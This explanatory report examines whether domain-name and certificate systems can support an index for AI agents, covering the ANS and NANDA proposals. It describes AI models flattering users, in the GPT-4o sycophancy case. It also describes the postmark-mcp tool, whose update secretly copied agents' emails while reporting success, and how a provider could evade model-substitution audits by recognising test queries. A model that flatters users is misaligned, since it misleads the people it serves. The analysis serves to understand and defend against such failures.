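# Where domain-name and PKI precedents break down for an AI agent index

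## Domain names, certificates and the proposals for an agent index

An agent index is a directory in which software can look up an AI agent by name, learn where to reach it and read what its operator or others claim about it. An AI agent here means software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling services, spending money or contacting other agents. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change or stop it. A company whose agents deal only with one another needs only its own list of them. A shared index is useful when agents from firms that don't know each other interact, because there may be no person present to judge whether the other side is genuine.

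Designers of such indexes look to two systems that already serve websites. The Domain Name System (DNS) is a distributed directory that turns names such as example.com into network addresses. The web's public-key infrastructure (web PKI) consists of certificates, the organisations that issue them and the browser makers' rules about which issuers to trust. It lets a visitor check that the machine answering at a name holds a key belonging to whoever controls that name. Both systems work across the whole internet, and engineers designed them for websites that people visit.

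### One visit to a website

Suppose a clerk at a manufacturing company wants to visit a supplier's website at example.com. The supplier, known as the registrant, got that name by paying a yearly fee to a registrar, a retailer of domain names such as GoDaddy. The registrar entered the name with the registry, the organisation that keeps the master list for one ending, here .com. That list points to the name servers that store the address of the supplier's web server, rather than storing the address itself. The supplier, or a hosting company acting for it, edits the records on those name servers.

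The root, a short file that lists the name servers for every ending, sits above the registries. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit, coordinates the root, accredits registrars and holds contracts with the registries of general endings such as .com. Country endings such as .fr mostly follow national arrangements.

When the clerk types the name, the browser passes it to a resolver, a lookup server that an internet provider or an employer usually runs. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com. One of those refers it to the supplier's name servers, and one of these returns the address. Each answer carries a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds for which the resolver may store it. Because of this storage, called caching, most of the world's lookups never reach the root or the registries.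 But when the supplier moves its site, some visitors keep getting the old address until the stored copy expires. *Upgrade or Switch* (Raskar, Chari et al., 2025), a critique of building on the DNS, puts this delay at hours usually and 24 to 48 hours at worst, because some internet providers keep answers for longer than the domain's owner specified.

An attacker could still tamper with the answer on its way to the clerk. DNSSEC guards against this by signing DNS records, but many domains don't use it. So when the browser reaches the server, it separately checks the server's certificate, a statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that binds a cryptographic key to the name example.com. Before signing, the CA made the applicant demonstrate control of the name, usually through an automated protocol called ACME. The CA issues a random token, the applicant places it in a DNS record or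 at a set web address under the domain, and the CA checks that it is there.

The browser then checks that the name in the certificate matches the name the clerk typed and that the certificate is in date. It also checks that the chain of signatures leads to a CA on its own list. The server must prove, with a fresh signature, that it holds the private half of the key. A CA can revoke (withdraw) a certificate before it expires, though browsers differ in how thoroughly they check for revocation.

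Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which certificate authorities (CAs) their software trusts. Each runs a root programme, a set of rules for admitting and removing CAs. The CA/Browser Forum, made up of CAs and browser makers, sets the common minimum, known as the Baseline Requirements. ICANN has no part in it. One group of organisations assigns domain names, a second certifies which key belongs to a name, and the browser makers decide which certifiers to trust. The relying party, meaning the person or software that acts on a name or certificate, sees almost none of this and pays for none of it directly.

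### The payment agent and the invoice

*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification for naming agents, gives an example in which a software agent, rather than a clerk, handles a company's payments. The agent receives an order to wire $50,000 to an invoicing agent that appears to act for one of the company's suppliers. The invoicing agent offers a web address with a valid certificate as its credentials, and the payment agent has to decide whether it is the supplier's agent or a fake. An attacker could have registered a look-alike domain and obtained a valid certificate for it, because the most common kind of certificate shows only that its holder controls the domain.

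The draft adds a second difficulty, which arises even when the supplier is genuine. The supplier passes a security audit, then changes the model behind its agent without telling anyone. The certificate is still valid and the address still works, but the audit describes code that is no longer in use.

Look-alike domains are an old problem on the web. The clerk might fall for one too, but can remember last month's invoice or telephone the supplier. The silent change of model has no close equivalent in the clerk's visit. People who read a supplier's price list seldom care which version of the server software delivered it, but a firm that lets an agent send money to another agent may care a good deal about how the other agent has changed since somebody last examined it.

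### ANS: an agent's identity hung on a domain name

Most emerging open standards aim to set up something parallel at the level of the DNS root, according to Computer Weekly's *Linux Foundation details intent to launch Agent Name Service*. The Agent Name Service (ANS) needs no new root. An operator uses a domain it already holds to apply to a registration authority, which works alongside the DNS and which the April 2026 draft compares to a notary.

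The application contains the domain, a version number, at least one endpoint (an address at which the agent accepts requests) and a request for a certificate. The registration authority tests control of the domain through ACME, as a CA would, and then arranges two certificates. The server certificate is an ordinary web certificate from a public CA. It is tied to the hostname and remains valid when the software changes. The identity certificate contains the agent's full ANS name, such as ans://v1.0.0.sentiment-analyzer.example.com. Because this name includes the version number, each change to the software requires a new registration.

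A private CA has to issue the identity certificate, because the Baseline Requirements forbid public CAs from putting an identifier of this form into a web server's certificate. Browsers and operating systems do not recognise the private CA, so a payment agent can check an identity certificate only after its operator, or the ANS software kit, has installed that CA's root key. The identity certificate, which is the new part of the scheme, therefore lacks the backing of browser root programmes that the server certificate has.

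Once it has both certificates, the registration authority enters the registration in a transparency log, a public record that it can add to and in which anyone can detect later changes or removals. The log is a tree of hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. Each hash covers those beneath it, so the one at the top covers the whole log. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For a log of *n* entries it takes ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes, so 30 are enough for a billion registrations. A consistency proof shows that entries were only added between two dates. Finally, the operator publishes records in the DNS. One gives the agent's protocol and the location of its description, and another points to its entry in the log.

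How far the payment agent uses all this is up to its own operator. Courtney and colleagues define three tiers of checking:

- Bronze is the ordinary certificate check, as in the clerk's browser.
- Silver adds a comparison with a fingerprint of the certificate that the invoicing agent's operator has published in the DNS under DNSSEC.
- Gold adds the log entry.

A tier describes the checks a client made on one occasion, so two clients may reach different tiers with the same invoicing agent. At Gold, the payment agent has confirmed that whoever controls the domain registered this version on a given date, and that the record has not changed since. The payment agent also presents its own identity certificate when it connects, so both agents are identified by name. When a clerk visits a website, only the website is identified this way.

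The ANS registration authority does not run a search service, but other companies can read the log and build competing agent indexes from it. The draft limits the authority to establishing who an agent is, so it does not assess conduct. Other parties would supply two further layers for that, with outside attestors handling audits and scoring services handling transaction histories.

ANS gained institutional backing before its text was settled. The draft by Courtney and colleagues is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, and had an expiry date of 15 October 2026. Rudra (2026) points out in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* that such drafts have no formal standing at the IETF. On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects, took ANS on as a project.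 It came with a specification in seven documents and the support of eleven organisations, including GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Salesforce and the certificate authority DigiCert. One other Linux Foundation project, the AGNTCY agent directory, can already verify ANS identities.

It is safer to call the specification a draft. The project's own site, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the documents as "drafts under active development", although the foundation's announcement calls the specification "formalized". All seven documents were numbered 0.1.0 or 0.2.0 in mid-November, according to Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), a machine-written summary of reporting by the French outlet ActuIA. On 16 November a GoDaddy employee proposed relabelling them "Active", but the project had not adopted the change by 19 November.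 According to the same summary, the identity certificate is now optional, whereas in April every registration had to include a request for one. If that is right, an operator could register an agent with only one of the two certificates just described.

GoDaddy has a large role in the project for now. It published the first code, and Rudra reports that its people hold three of the five seats on the steering committee. The charter requires an election within twelve months, after which no company may hold half or more of the seats.

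### NANDA: a small index that points elsewhere

The other main design comes from NANDA, a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with contributors from companies such as Akamai and Cisco. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) argues that the DNS changes too slowly for agents that may move between servers every few seconds, and that a domain certificate establishes too little about an agent. Its design has three tiers, separated by how often the information changes.

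The top tier is the index. Given an agent's name, it returns a signed record of at most 120 bytes, containing an identifier, a TTL and pointers to further information. The operator rarely has to change the record because it omits what the agent can do and, usually, where it is currently running. The paper estimates that the index would need about ten thousand times fewer writes than the DNS. The size limit looks tight. In the paper's sample record, the one pointer not marked optional is 56 characters long and the specified signature type takes 64 bytes. Together they fill all 120 bytes, leaving no room for the agent's identifier, so records would need shorter addresses or a compact encoding to fit.

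The pointer leads to the second tier, a document called AgentFacts. It lists the agent's capabilities, its endpoints and any audits or certifications, each signed by an issuer in a standard format for digital credentials. An operator can keep the document on its own site and revise it without changing the index. The operator can also place a copy with a third party, so prospective customers can read it without revealing their interest to the operator.

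Live routing is the bottom tier. Stable endpoints have a TTL of one to six hours, rotating endpoints five to fifteen minutes, and short-lived routing tokens 30 to 60 seconds. An operator may also run a routing service that picks a server for each request based on load, location or the skill required. The index can point callers directly to that service if they do not need to read the AgentFacts first.

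In the $50,000 case, the payment agent would look up the invoicing agent's name, receive the short record, fetch the AgentFacts and check the issuers' signatures against a list of issuers its operator accepts before connecting. What these checks establish depends on who the issuers are and what they examined. The index may also send the payment agent to a registry that the supplier runs. The NANDA paper describes the index as a quilt, with some agents registered in it directly and others kept in a company's or government's registry, to which the index only points.

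NANDA's published design is less advanced than that of ANS. *Beyond DNS* is a research paper from July 2025, not a specification under a standards body, and its own scorecard lists two of seven goals, fast endpoint changes and private lookups, as only partly specified. The design also departs less from the web than the paper's title suggests. The pointers in the sample record are ordinary web addresses, so to follow one, the payment agent has to resolve a domain name and check a certificate, just as the clerk's browser did.

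### The argument from precedent and the argument against it

Sine (2026) makes the fullest public case for reuse in a Fortune article, *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*. He is an interested party, as chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to ANS. He argues that the DNS made the internet navigable by replacing the numerical addresses users had to know with names, which also gave businesses a durable public presence on which to build a reputation. Agents now need a shared way to know whom they are dealing with, he says, and the DNS already provides this for the web and email and can readily adapt. If it does not, he expects that each platform will identify agents in its own way, and that one company's agents will work best with that company's preferred merchants.

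The last step of the argument matters most, and it does not depend on GoDaddy's interests. A registrant can move a domain name from one hosting company to another, so an identity built on the name does not belong to whichever platform runs the agent. Extending the existing systems would also be faster than building new ones, as critics concede. *Upgrade or Switch*, by Raskar and colleagues, allows 12 to 18 months for extending them and three to five years for specifying and starting new ones. The shorter estimate is optimistic, since it includes worldwide adoption of IPv6, the newer form of internet address, which the same paper puts at about 44% of traffic. But existing software would keep working throughout, and nobody would have to agree on a new root.

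Sine overstates the precedent in two places. He credits the DNS with letting users tell Amazon's servers from an imitation, but on the web that assurance comes mainly from certificates. Courtney, who also works at GoDaddy, and colleagues state explicitly that the DNS does not verify identity. Sine also writes that the Agent Name Service (ANS) would let agents confirm what other agents are authorised to do. According to the ANS project itself, the service establishes identity, and applications decide what a peer may do.

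*Upgrade or Switch* cites dial-up internet access as a precedent against reuse. Dial-up ran over telephone lines because they were already there, and it served until people wanted fast connections that were always on. Raskar and colleagues write that the web went through similar stages: static pages, then services that other programs call, then short-lived programs triggered by events. Engineers adapted the old infrastructure to each stage. Raskar and colleagues argue that agents cross three thresholds at which adapting it no longer works. An agent must find and assess unknown peers within milliseconds. When it delegates a power to a helper, it must be able to revoke that power immediately. Its counterparts will also want proof of what code it runs and what it has done, which control of a domain cannot provide. The paper considers three options: upgrading the present systems, switching to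 new ones, or combining the two in phases.

Some of the paper's figures don't apply to the proposals now under discussion. It calculates that leasing an IPv4 address (the older and scarcer kind) for each of a trillion agents would cost about $400 billion a month. ANS doesn't require a separate address for each agent, because many hostnames can share one, as they do on the web today. The point about speed is more serious, but it rests on an assumption about what agents will need. The same authors list as unknown whether discovery and authentication must take 5, 50 or 500 milliseconds, and say that nobody has measured the thresholds. A payment agent handling a $50,000 transaction with a new supplier could wait several seconds without harm, but an agent that hires hundreds of helpers for a minute's work could not.

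On the third threshold, Raskar and colleagues object in *Beyond DNS* that a certificate shows who owns a domain but nothing about an agent's code or behaviour. The ANS draft accepts this and assigns conduct to other layers. The two camps disagree about whether the missing assurance can be added on top of domain names, or whether agents differ so much from websites that domain names are the wrong foundation.

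### Six conditions under which the old systems worked

Domain names and certificates never gave a relying party much assurance, but that was sufficient because other conditions on the web made up for what they left out. Six of those conditions matter for an agent index.

1. The name picks out what the relying party cares about. The clerk wants to reach the supplier, and example.com stands for the supplier whatever software happens to run behind it.

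2. A certifier can check cheaply what it certifies. Control of a domain comes down to whether a token appears in the right place. A machine can look for it in seconds, which is how some CAs manage to issue certificates free of charge.

3. The certified party waits for others to make contact. A website stays at its name. The clerk chooses the name and the browser checks it before the clerk hands anything over, and nobody has to certify the clerk.

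4. Somebody corrects errors before they do much harm. An out-of-date DNS record usually means a page that fails to load for a few hours. A person who lands on a false page may still hesitate, make a telephone call or ask the bank to stop a payment.

5. Somebody can punish a bad certifier. In 2011 intruders obtained false certificates from the Dutch authority DigiNotar. Browser makers struck it from their lists, and it was bankrupt within weeks. The penalty bites because a handful of companies control the lists that nearly every visitor relies on.

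6. The central body can stay out of conduct. ICANN can keep names unique without forming a view on whether the supplier ships its goods or inflates its invoices. Courts, banks, police forces and hosting companies deal with that, and they can usually find a person or a company to hold responsible.

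## What a name refers to when the agent behind it changes

A clerk who types example.com only wants to reach the supplier. A payment agent told to send $50,000 may identify the supplier's invoicing agent by a similar name, such as invoices.example.com. But the company that runs the payment agent also wants to know that the invoicing agent will bill only for goods that arrived, give the right bank details and keep the deal confidential. The invoicing agent's behavior can change in any of these respects while its name stays the same.

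### Six things the name could stand for

| Referent | For the supplier's invoicing agent | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The server that answers at invoices.example.com | The operator or its hosting company |
| Operator | The supplier, as a company | Whoever buys the company or the domain |
| Declared version | "1.0.0", as the operator registered it | The operator |
| Model | The language model that reads requests and writes replies | The model's provider, or the operator by switching models |
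| Configuration | Standing instructions, tools and memory | The operator, the tools' authors, and anyone whose messages end up in the memory |
| Pattern of behaviour | Bills correctly and keeps customers' data private | Anyone who changes the code, model or configuration |

The DNS supplies the address, and a web certificate partly identifies the operator. ANS adds a declared version. Neither ANS nor NANDA includes the model or the configuration in the name.

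*Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025), an earlier design, proposed longer names such as a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa, which gives the agent's protocol, label, capability, provider, version and a note about its deployment. The April 2026 draft keeps only the version and the host. The shorter form is easier to maintain because each extra part can go out of date. If the translation agent also began summarising documents, its old name would describe it badly, and partners who had stored that name would have to replace it.

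It can also be unclear who counts as an agent's operator. In the draft by Courtney and colleagues, the provider identifier belongs to whoever controls the domain, who may not have written the software. A supplier that rents its invoicing agent from a software company would appear in the index under its own name, though it may know little about how the agent works.

### Changes that leave the name alone

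A code release is the easiest change to track. The operator decides on it, has a record of it and can announce it.

An edited instruction is harder to see from outside. Most agents work from a system prompt, which is text sent to the model with every request, and one new line in it can change what the agent does without any change to the code or the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. At the time, two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. An operator may therefore not know about a change its own staff made.

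Memory can change how an agent behaves without anyone deciding to change it. Raskar and colleagues compare an agent with a static page and with a cloud function, a short program that runs once per request. The page and the function keep nothing between requests, whereas an agent has long-term memory and can revise its own plans. Two identical copies of version 1.0.0 could answer the same question differently a month later, with no obvious point at which someone would have given either a new version number.

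The model behind an agent can also change. Most operators rent one through an API, and the provider may replace it or quantise it (store its numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run). The provider may also break something by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

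A naming scheme that relies on operators to report changes will miss many of these, since the operator can't report what it hasn't noticed.

### postmark-mcp: a tool that turned within two days

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI models to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that an MCP server called postmark-mcp was stealing email. It was a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, that let AI assistants send messages through the email service Postmark. According to Koi, it worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then added a line that blind-copied every outgoing message to its developer's address.

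Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) compares the harmless version 1.0.15 with version 1.0.18 and finds that line to be the only notable difference. An assistant using the tool had no way to notice, because after each message the tool reported success with the recipient and subject but left out the blind copy. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept running.

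According to Snyk, the tool's first version appeared on 15 September and version 1.0.18 on 17 September, so the harmless versions lasted about two days. That doesn't fit Koi's presentation of the case as a warning about tools that are legitimate for months and then turn malicious. The scale is also uncertain. The Hacker News (2025) gives 1,643 total downloads. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were affected by assuming that a fifth of some 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use.

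The name was also misleading about the operator. Postmark had an MCP server with the same name on GitHub, but had never published it on npm. Domain-based names would have helped here, because a developer looking for a tool under Postmark's domain would not have found the impostor. But domain-based names would not have exposed the added line. If the supplier's invoicing agent had been using the package and had installed the update on 17 September, its address, operator, model and instructions would have stayed the same, but a stranger would have started receiving a copy of every invoice.

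Once Koi had found the line, version numbers let people check whether their copy was affected. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, gives 1.0.16 as the version in which the package turned malicious. But a declared version may not match the code. In the same package, the release that npm listed as 1.0.18 contained a file giving the version as 1.0.14, and the server reported its version to assistants as 1.0.0.

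### GPT-4o: a model that changed and changed back

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. Late on Sunday the 27th, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week.

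In less than a week, the name GPT-4o referred to the old model, the updated model, the updated model with new instructions, and then the old model again. Since May 2024, OpenAI had by then released five major updates to the model in ChatGPT under that name.

In OpenAI's tests before release, the standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch check for sycophancy and went ahead. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined badly, though each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of a user made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

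OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. This matters for any scheme in which operators number their own releases, because a number such as 1.0.1 or 2.0.0 reflects how large the operator believes a change to be. OpenAI had a large testing programme and honestly believed this change was small.

ChatGPT is a finished product, however. Companies that build agents can often rent a model under a dated name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is supposed to stay the same. The April episode doesn't show whether models under dated names change. Researchers have tested that separately.

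### Do model services supply the model they advertise?

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues used these to detect changes in an endpoint cheaply. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints at ten providers and asked for one token in reply. They then compared the average log probabilities in adjacent windows of 24 samples. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only when the difference was large in itself and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average.

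Thirty-seven suspected changes appeared on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and none appeared on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Observation time across all endpoints totaled 42.8 years, which gives a rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

These changes are only suspected because the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or new serving software. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the provider split text into tokens. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also works only where an API returns log probabilities, and 23% of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter did. Still, an operator that rents an open-weight model should probably allow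 for an unannounced shift about once a year, and the result for OpenAI suggests that providers can keep a dated name stable.

The method in the 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues does not need log probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output, so even a tiny change in the model changes the text. Such prompts were easy to find on most of 131 endpoints. Both methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so neither can establish that it was serving the advertised model at the start.

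A tester needs a reference for that. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that unofficially resell access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google. It identified 17 such services, whose endpoints appeared in 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three popular ones, for a total of 24 endpoints. Its main tool sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised, and three more were unusually far from the official version. GPT-5 from two of the resellers most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like the larger GPT-4o, so not every mismatch was a downgrade.

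In a trial on endpoints whose models the researchers knew, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints serving the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. But these are grey-market services, mostly run by individuals who don't disclose their identities, so the figures don't show how often mainstream providers substitute models.

The endpoints advertised as Gemini-2.5-flash matched that model at all three resellers, and two of them showed no unusual distance from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, however, the official service scored 83.82% while the resellers averaged about 37%. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. If the matches are right, the resellers ran the model they advertised, and an index entry that correctly named it would not have warned users about the lower accuracy.

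A dishonest provider could also mix models, sending one request in ten to a cheaper one. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this. Detection is difficult because honest providers also differ from one another, since they add their own system prompts or adjust how randomly tokens are chosen. The method scores how surprising each reply would be if it came from the claimed model, corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the replies that still look odd.

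The method for detecting substituted models had a false-alarm rate of no more than 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. When 10% of replies came from a substitute, it detected this with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Two older tests, which the researchers recalibrated to allow for the same honest variation, caught none of these substitutions in the set-ups where they were run. However, when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, and requests used ordinary settings, the method missed every 10% substitution and caught only 7% of cases in which a quarter of replies came from the substitute. A version number is supposed to reveal this kind of change. The method also needs a copy of the claimed model, so it can't check closed models. The researchers mixed the replies themselves, so their results don't show how common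 substitution is in practice.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider that knew about such audits might evade them by recognising specially constructed test queries and routing them to the genuine model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) likewise lists benchmark evasion as a form that substitution could take. The payment agent is in a weaker position than these researchers because they sent prompts straight to a model, whereas it talks to the invoicing agent, whose instructions and tools sit between it and the model. The supplier could run such tests on its own model provider, but its customers mostly could not.

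### Websites change too

One fair objection is that an agent's name need not change whenever its software does. A shop keeps its domain when it alters its checkout, and programs have long called other programs at web addresses that stay the same through many releases.

The objection holds for anything that a person reads, such as the clerk's price list. The payment agent is in a different position because it delegates, handing over money or confidential data first and learning only afterwards, if at all, what the other agent did with it. It bases its trust on past evidence, such as an audit or a run of correct invoices. That evidence is useful only to the extent that the agent now answering resembles the one that was audited or sent the invoices.

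Shoppers also delegate, since they pay before the goods arrive and rely on the merchant, who owes a refund for a failed order whichever version of the checkout software processed it. So a name that refers to the operator is enough when the operator is identifiable, solvent and liable, and money can make up for the loss. That is probably true for most invoices, but not for the emails that postmark-mcp copied, because a refund cannot restore their confidentiality.

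Software updates are a closer comparison than web pages. Someone who installs an update gives new code the old code's powers under the same name, usually without reading it. Developers can protect themselves reasonably well by pinning a version, storing a hash of its files and refusing anything that doesn't match. Anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would have avoided the added line.

Pinning works because the developer holds a copy. The payment agent never receives a copy of the invoicing agent, which runs on the supplier's machines and sends only replies. The payment agent can request version 1.0.0, but it cannot check whether that version sent the reply. Pinning therefore suits tools and open-weight models that an operator installs itself, but it gives little help to other companies that deal with the finished agent. Even for the operator, a hash is less useful than it is with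 ordinary software, because an unchanged model file can behave differently with new instructions or more in its memory.

### What a versioned ANS name records

ANS tries to extend version control to those other companies by requiring a new registration for each change. Courtney and colleagues apply this rule to changes in capabilities and configuration as well as code. Even a one-line fix needs a new registration, though the ANS software kit reduces the work to a single command. Old and new versions can both remain active for as long as the operator likes, so a cautious partner could in principle stay with the version it had examined, but the draft's lookup procedure selects the highest version number it finds.

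According to the draft, these mechanisms together "prove which version was declared and when", which is accurate. The sample entry for the transparency log contains the domain, the version, identifiers for the operator, fingerprints of the two certificates, the DNS records and the relevant dates. It has no fingerprint of the code, the model or the instructions, so a supplier could register version 1.0.0 and run something else without creating any discrepancy in the log. An operator may add a list of software components to the agent's published description, but in the draft's example the operator itself vouches for that list.

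The declaration is still useful because, if an investigator later finds that the supplier ran different code, the log holds dated evidence of a false statement. The declaration is much less useful when the supplier was honest and its model provider changed something without notice, because no one would have known to register a new version.

The same code can also have two different version numbers. To undo a faulty release under ANS, an operator registers the old code again under a new number, such as 1.0.2, and revokes the faulty version. If OpenAI had followed this rule in April 2025, the restored GPT-4o would have had a higher number than the update it replaced, and its name would not have shown that it was the earlier model.

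The draft does provide for continuing checks, through a service called the Agent Integrity Monitor. It makes three comparisons:

- whether the agent's DNS records still exist and pass DNSSEC validation
- whether the hash of its published description, the Trust Card, matches the hash in the log
- whether the hash of each schema, the formal list of inputs that a service accepts, matches the hash in the Trust Card

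This would catch an attacker who had redirected a DNS record to a hostile site, the example given in the draft, which calls for DNS changes to be detected within 24 hours. It would not have caught the line in postmark-mcp. The code that Snyk reproduces lists eight inputs for the basic email function, from the recipient to the attachments, and a blind copy is not among them. The author put the extra address inside the function, so the list of inputs and its hash would not have changed. OpenAI also did not need to change a DNS record or a schema to make GPT-4o more flattering. The monitor inspects records and documents, and the draft leaves proof of what code is running to future work.

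If reputation scores were attached to a versioned name, a supplier would lose its record with every release, even one that only fixed a spelling mistake. Courtney and colleagues expect scoring services to attach scores to the domain instead, so that the history carries over between versions. But then a supplier that swaps its model also keeps the record it earned with the old one. Each log entry points to the version it replaced, so a scoring service could give less weight to older versions. How much less would depend on what had changed, which the log doesn't contain.

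### The load of weekly changes

The draft sets a capacity threshold of 1,000 registrations an hour for a registration authority. An authority working at that rate around the clock could keep up with about 24,000 agents that each change daily, or 168,000 that each change weekly. A billion agents that change weekly would need roughly 6,000 such authorities.

The threshold is a target for builders, not a physical limit. An authority could add servers, the design allows for many authorities, and according to the draft, the log is expected to hold billions of entries. The number of agents an authority could serve also depends on what counts as a change. Chauvin and colleagues saw model endpoints shift about 0.86 times a year in 2025. If agents needed a new version only that often, a single authority could serve around ten million of them. If new memories counted as changes, an agent might need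 a new version after every conversation.

Changes are harder for an index to handle when they affect many agents at once. Suppose a provider updates a model that a million registered agents depend on. At 1,000 an hour, re-registering them all would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and many would run under version numbers issued for the old model in the meantime. It would take less work for the provider to publish the change once, in a separate record, and for each agent's entry to point to that record. The agent's name could then stay the same, and a relying party that cared about the model could look it up separately, as long as the provider reported its changes truthfully.

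## What proof of domain control does and does not show

A certificate authority (CA) can test whether an applicant controls a domain name without relying on the applicant's word, whereas customers have to take a provider's report about its own model on trust.

An ownership attestation is a signed statement that a given party controls a name or a key. On the web, this statement is a certificate. It shows that whoever requested it could publish material chosen by the certificate authority under the domain name at some point before the certificate took effect.

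The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* says that a registrant is sometimes called a domain's owner but more properly has the right to control how the name is used. The usual test shows whether the applicant can change what appears at the name, not whether the applicant holds that right. A hosting company can pass it, and so can a thief with the password to the DNS account.

### A domain-validation challenge

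Suppose the supplier wants a certificate for invoices.example.com.

1. The supplier creates a pair of keys and sends the CA the public one, along with the name.
2. The CA replies with a random value that it has made for this request alone. The value has at least 112 bits of entropy, so a single guess has about one chance in 5 × 10³³ of being right.
3. The supplier publishes the value in a DNS record or in a file at a set address on its site.
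4. The CA looks for it, checking any DNSSEC signatures on the way.
5. The CA repeats the check from at least four other places, each 500 km or more from the rest. Only one of the four may fail to find the value. From 15 December 2026 the minimum rises to five places.
6. The CA checks that the domain's DNS records don't reserve the name for other CAs, and signs the certificate.

Certificate authorities (CAs) check domain control from several distant places to guard against attacks on internet routing. An attacker who announces false routes can divert a CA's request to their own server and return the right value without controlling the domain, but diverting requests from several places at once is harder. Attackers have obtained fraudulent certificates by announcing false routes, according to SecurityWeek's *New Issuance Requirements Improve HTTPS Certificate Validation*.

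A certificate can remain valid after its holder loses control of the domain. Under the limits in force since March 2026, a CA may rely on a successful test of domain control for 200 days, and the certificate it then issues may last another 200, so a certificate can still be valid up to 400 days after the last test. In March 2029, the limits fall to 10 days for relying on a test and 47 days for the certificate, which cuts the maximum to 57 days.

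Since November 2025, CAs have also been allowed to use a method that doesn't require a random value. The domain's holder publishes a standing DNS record that names the CA and the holder's account there, and the CA checks for it. This would suit an operator with thousands of agents, because the operator could leave one record in place. It also makes the account more valuable to a thief, who could obtain certificates for as long as the record remained.

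### Why control of a domain is easy to certify

The test gives a yes or a no, and two CAs that look at the same record should agree. It takes a few network requests. Anyone can repeat it. Another CA can set its own value, and so could the company behind the payment agent, if the supplier agreed to publish it.

The main strength of a domain-control check is that an applicant needs the ability the certificate attests in order to pass. Unless they have hijacked routes, someone who can publish a value at invoices.example.com controls what appears there, at least while the check lasts. By contrast, a company can tidy its books for an auditor's visit and neglect them afterwards.

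### A look-alike of the supplier's domain

Suppose an attacker registers example-invoices.com and asks for a certificate. The CA sends a random value, the attacker publishes it, and all the checks succeed. The CA has made no mistake, because the attacker does control example-invoices.com. But the payment agent needs evidence that the domain belongs to the supplier its company owes $50,000, and the checks don't provide it.

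The further checks in ANS don't help by themselves. The attacker can register an invoicing agent there too, and a payment agent that checked everything up to the Gold tier would find nothing wrong. A complaint might not remove the entry either. In the draft by Courtney and colleagues, the registration authority hides an agent from indexes after confirming that its live records differ from the log, but a fraudulent agent's records can match the log.

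For stricter certificates, the CA also checks the organisation's legal identity, but according to the same draft, few agent endpoints use them. ANS registrations have an optional field for a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies a company regardless of which domains it uses. The draft presents this field as a way to link a domain to an organisation. But these codes are public, so an attacker could copy the supplier's. The field is useful only if somebody has checked that the applicant is that company, and the draft leaves this check to a separate process "when applicable".

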